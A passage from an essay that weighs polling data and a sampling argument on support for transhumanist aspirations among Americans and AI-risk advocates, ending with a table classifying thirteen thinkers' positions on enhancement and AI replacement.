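The poll also asked voters about the Declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence: 69% agreed with it, 9% disagreed and 22% did neither. This is strong support for a ban, but someone who hoped to become posthuman after it ended could also agree. The institute describes the results as support for a "pro-human" future, although it published no questions about longevity drugs, genetic enhancement or brain implants.

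The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign on the subject, has asked about enhancement several times:

| Year and sample of American adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, about 2,000 | Would you want medical treatments that let you live to 120 or beyond? | 38% would and 56% would not. |
| 2016, about 4,700 | Would you want a brain chip that improved your concentration and thinking? | 32% would and 66% would not. |
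| 2021, about 10,300 | Would widespread use of brain chips that help people think faster and more accurately be good for society? | 13% thought it a good idea and 56% a bad one. |
| 2021, same survey | Would widespread use of gene editing to cut babies' risk of serious disease be good for society? | 39% thought it a good idea and 30% a bad one. |

The questions about society come closest to measuring support for the aspiration claim, although a person with a brain chip might be far from posthuman. The gene editing in the last question is meant to prevent disease, which probably explains why more people liked it. The questions from 2013 and 2016 measure what people want for themselves. None of the four measures support for the permission claim, since someone who would refuse a brain chip might still oppose a law that banned others from having one.

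In a 2016 Pew survey, more Americans were worried than enthusiastic about each of the enhancements described. In remarks reprinted in Afflictor's *Most People Are Not Really Pondering These Issues Very Much*, Lee Rainie of Pew contrasted this with Americans' general optimism about science, noting that most expected a cure for cancer within 50 years. Inequality was one reason for the worry. Gizmodo reported that about 73% expected inequality to grow if only the wealthy could get brain chips at first. Close to half nevertheless thought such changes to human abilities would be common within 50 years.

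The wish for a posthuman future is probably a minority view among Americans, judging by their answers about brain chips, because people who dislike a modest enhancement are unlikely to want a radical one. But 38% would like to live to 120 or beyond, and some of them might also want to live to 500.

About 30% of LessWrong users had signed up for cryonics or wanted to, which is less than the share of the public who wanted to live to 120. That does not make the public more transhumanist, because living to 120 through ordinary medicine sounds much more appealing than being preserved in liquid nitrogen for a century with a one-in-ten chance of revival.

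### What could we learn from 30 advocates?

A researcher could estimate how common the aspiration claim is by asking people chosen at random from a complete list of those who campaign against dangerous AI. If she asked 30 people and none of them held it, she could not conclude that the view was almost unknown, because the true share could still be about 10%.

If exactly 10% of all advocates held the claim, the chance that none of the 30 people she drew would hold it is 0.9^30, or about 4%. At a true share of 9.5%, the chance is 5%, the conventional cut-off for ruling a figure out. She could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share was below about 10%. If the true share were 5%, about one such survey in five would include no one who held the claim. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, she would need about 300 people, none of whom held the claim.

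The calculation works only if the names are chosen at random. Someone who wanted to refute Torres could choose 30 campaigners from churches and trade unions and might find no posthumanists, while someone who wanted to support Torres could choose 30 from the old extropians' mailing list and find little else. Neither list, however long, would support an estimate of the share of posthumanists among advocates in general. No complete list of advocates exists, but a researcher could make a decent start by drawing names from the signatories of the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

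She would also have to ask them, not just read what they had published. Most campaigners have never written about posthumans and could hold any opinion about them. If only a third of the advocates who held the aspiration claim had said so in public, finding no such statement from 30 randomly chosen advocates would be compatible with nearly 29% of all advocates holding it. Counting silence as agreement would be just as wrong. A trade unionist who campaigns alongside Soares and never objects to his hopes for strange new minds may not have heard of them.

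### Thirteen thinkers and the four claims

The 13 people in the table below were hand-picked from well-known people who have written or spoken about humanity's future, so the five who accept the aspiration claim can't be used to estimate how common that view is. The table does show that AI-risk thinkers disagree about three of the four claims. The exception is permission, which nobody in the table rejects outright.

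A dash means that the statements discussed so far do not settle the person's view, though the person may have expressed one elsewhere. Anyone who rejects the aspiration claim must also reject the loss claim, so their answer is the same in both columns. Some of the other entries rest on a brief remark. For example, Hardin quotes Aguirre describing the pro-human movement as "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". This shows that he opposes companies replacing people, but not what he would think of a replacement that humanity had chosen.

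| Thinker | Permission | Aspiration | Loss | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Accepts: wants to make researchers more intelligent (2025) | Accepts: sees no upper limit to the good of life and intelligence (2007) | – | Rejects for an AI that lacks human values (2009) |
| Nick Bostrom | Accepts: favours free choice (2005) | Accepts: it could be good for most people (2008) | Close to it in 2002; by 2013 he wrote of technological maturity instead | – |
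| Nate Soares | Accepts: wants to make researchers more intelligent (2025) | Accepts: wants humanity to become new sorts of minds (2022) | Close to it: giving up superintelligence for ever would be a catastrophic mistake (2022) | Rejects for an AI that does not care about varied and happy lives |
| Toby Ord | – | Accepts, with warnings about the risks (2020) | Suggests it: staying as we are may squander most of our potential (2020) | – |
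| Scott Alexander | Accepts for "those who want to be transformed" | Accepts for the same people | Close to it: objects to banning smarter-than-human AI for ever (2026) | – |
| Paul Christiano | – | – | – | Accepts a "good successor" as a fallback (2018) |
| Daniel Faggella | – | – | – | Accepts a "worthy successor" |
| Anthony Aguirre | Accepts for longer life; calls genetic upgrades "double-edged" (2025) | – | – | Rejects a corporate race to replace people (2026) |
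| Geoffrey Miller | Open to embryo selection (2013) | – | – | Rejects (2025) |
| Dan Hendrycks | – | – | – | Rejects (2026) |
| Bill Joy | Depends on the danger to others (2000) | Rejects (2000) | Rejects | Rejects (2000) |
| Paul Kingsnorth | Leaves each person to decide what to refuse (2025) | Rejects (2025) | Rejects | Rejects (2025) |
| Émile Torres | – | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
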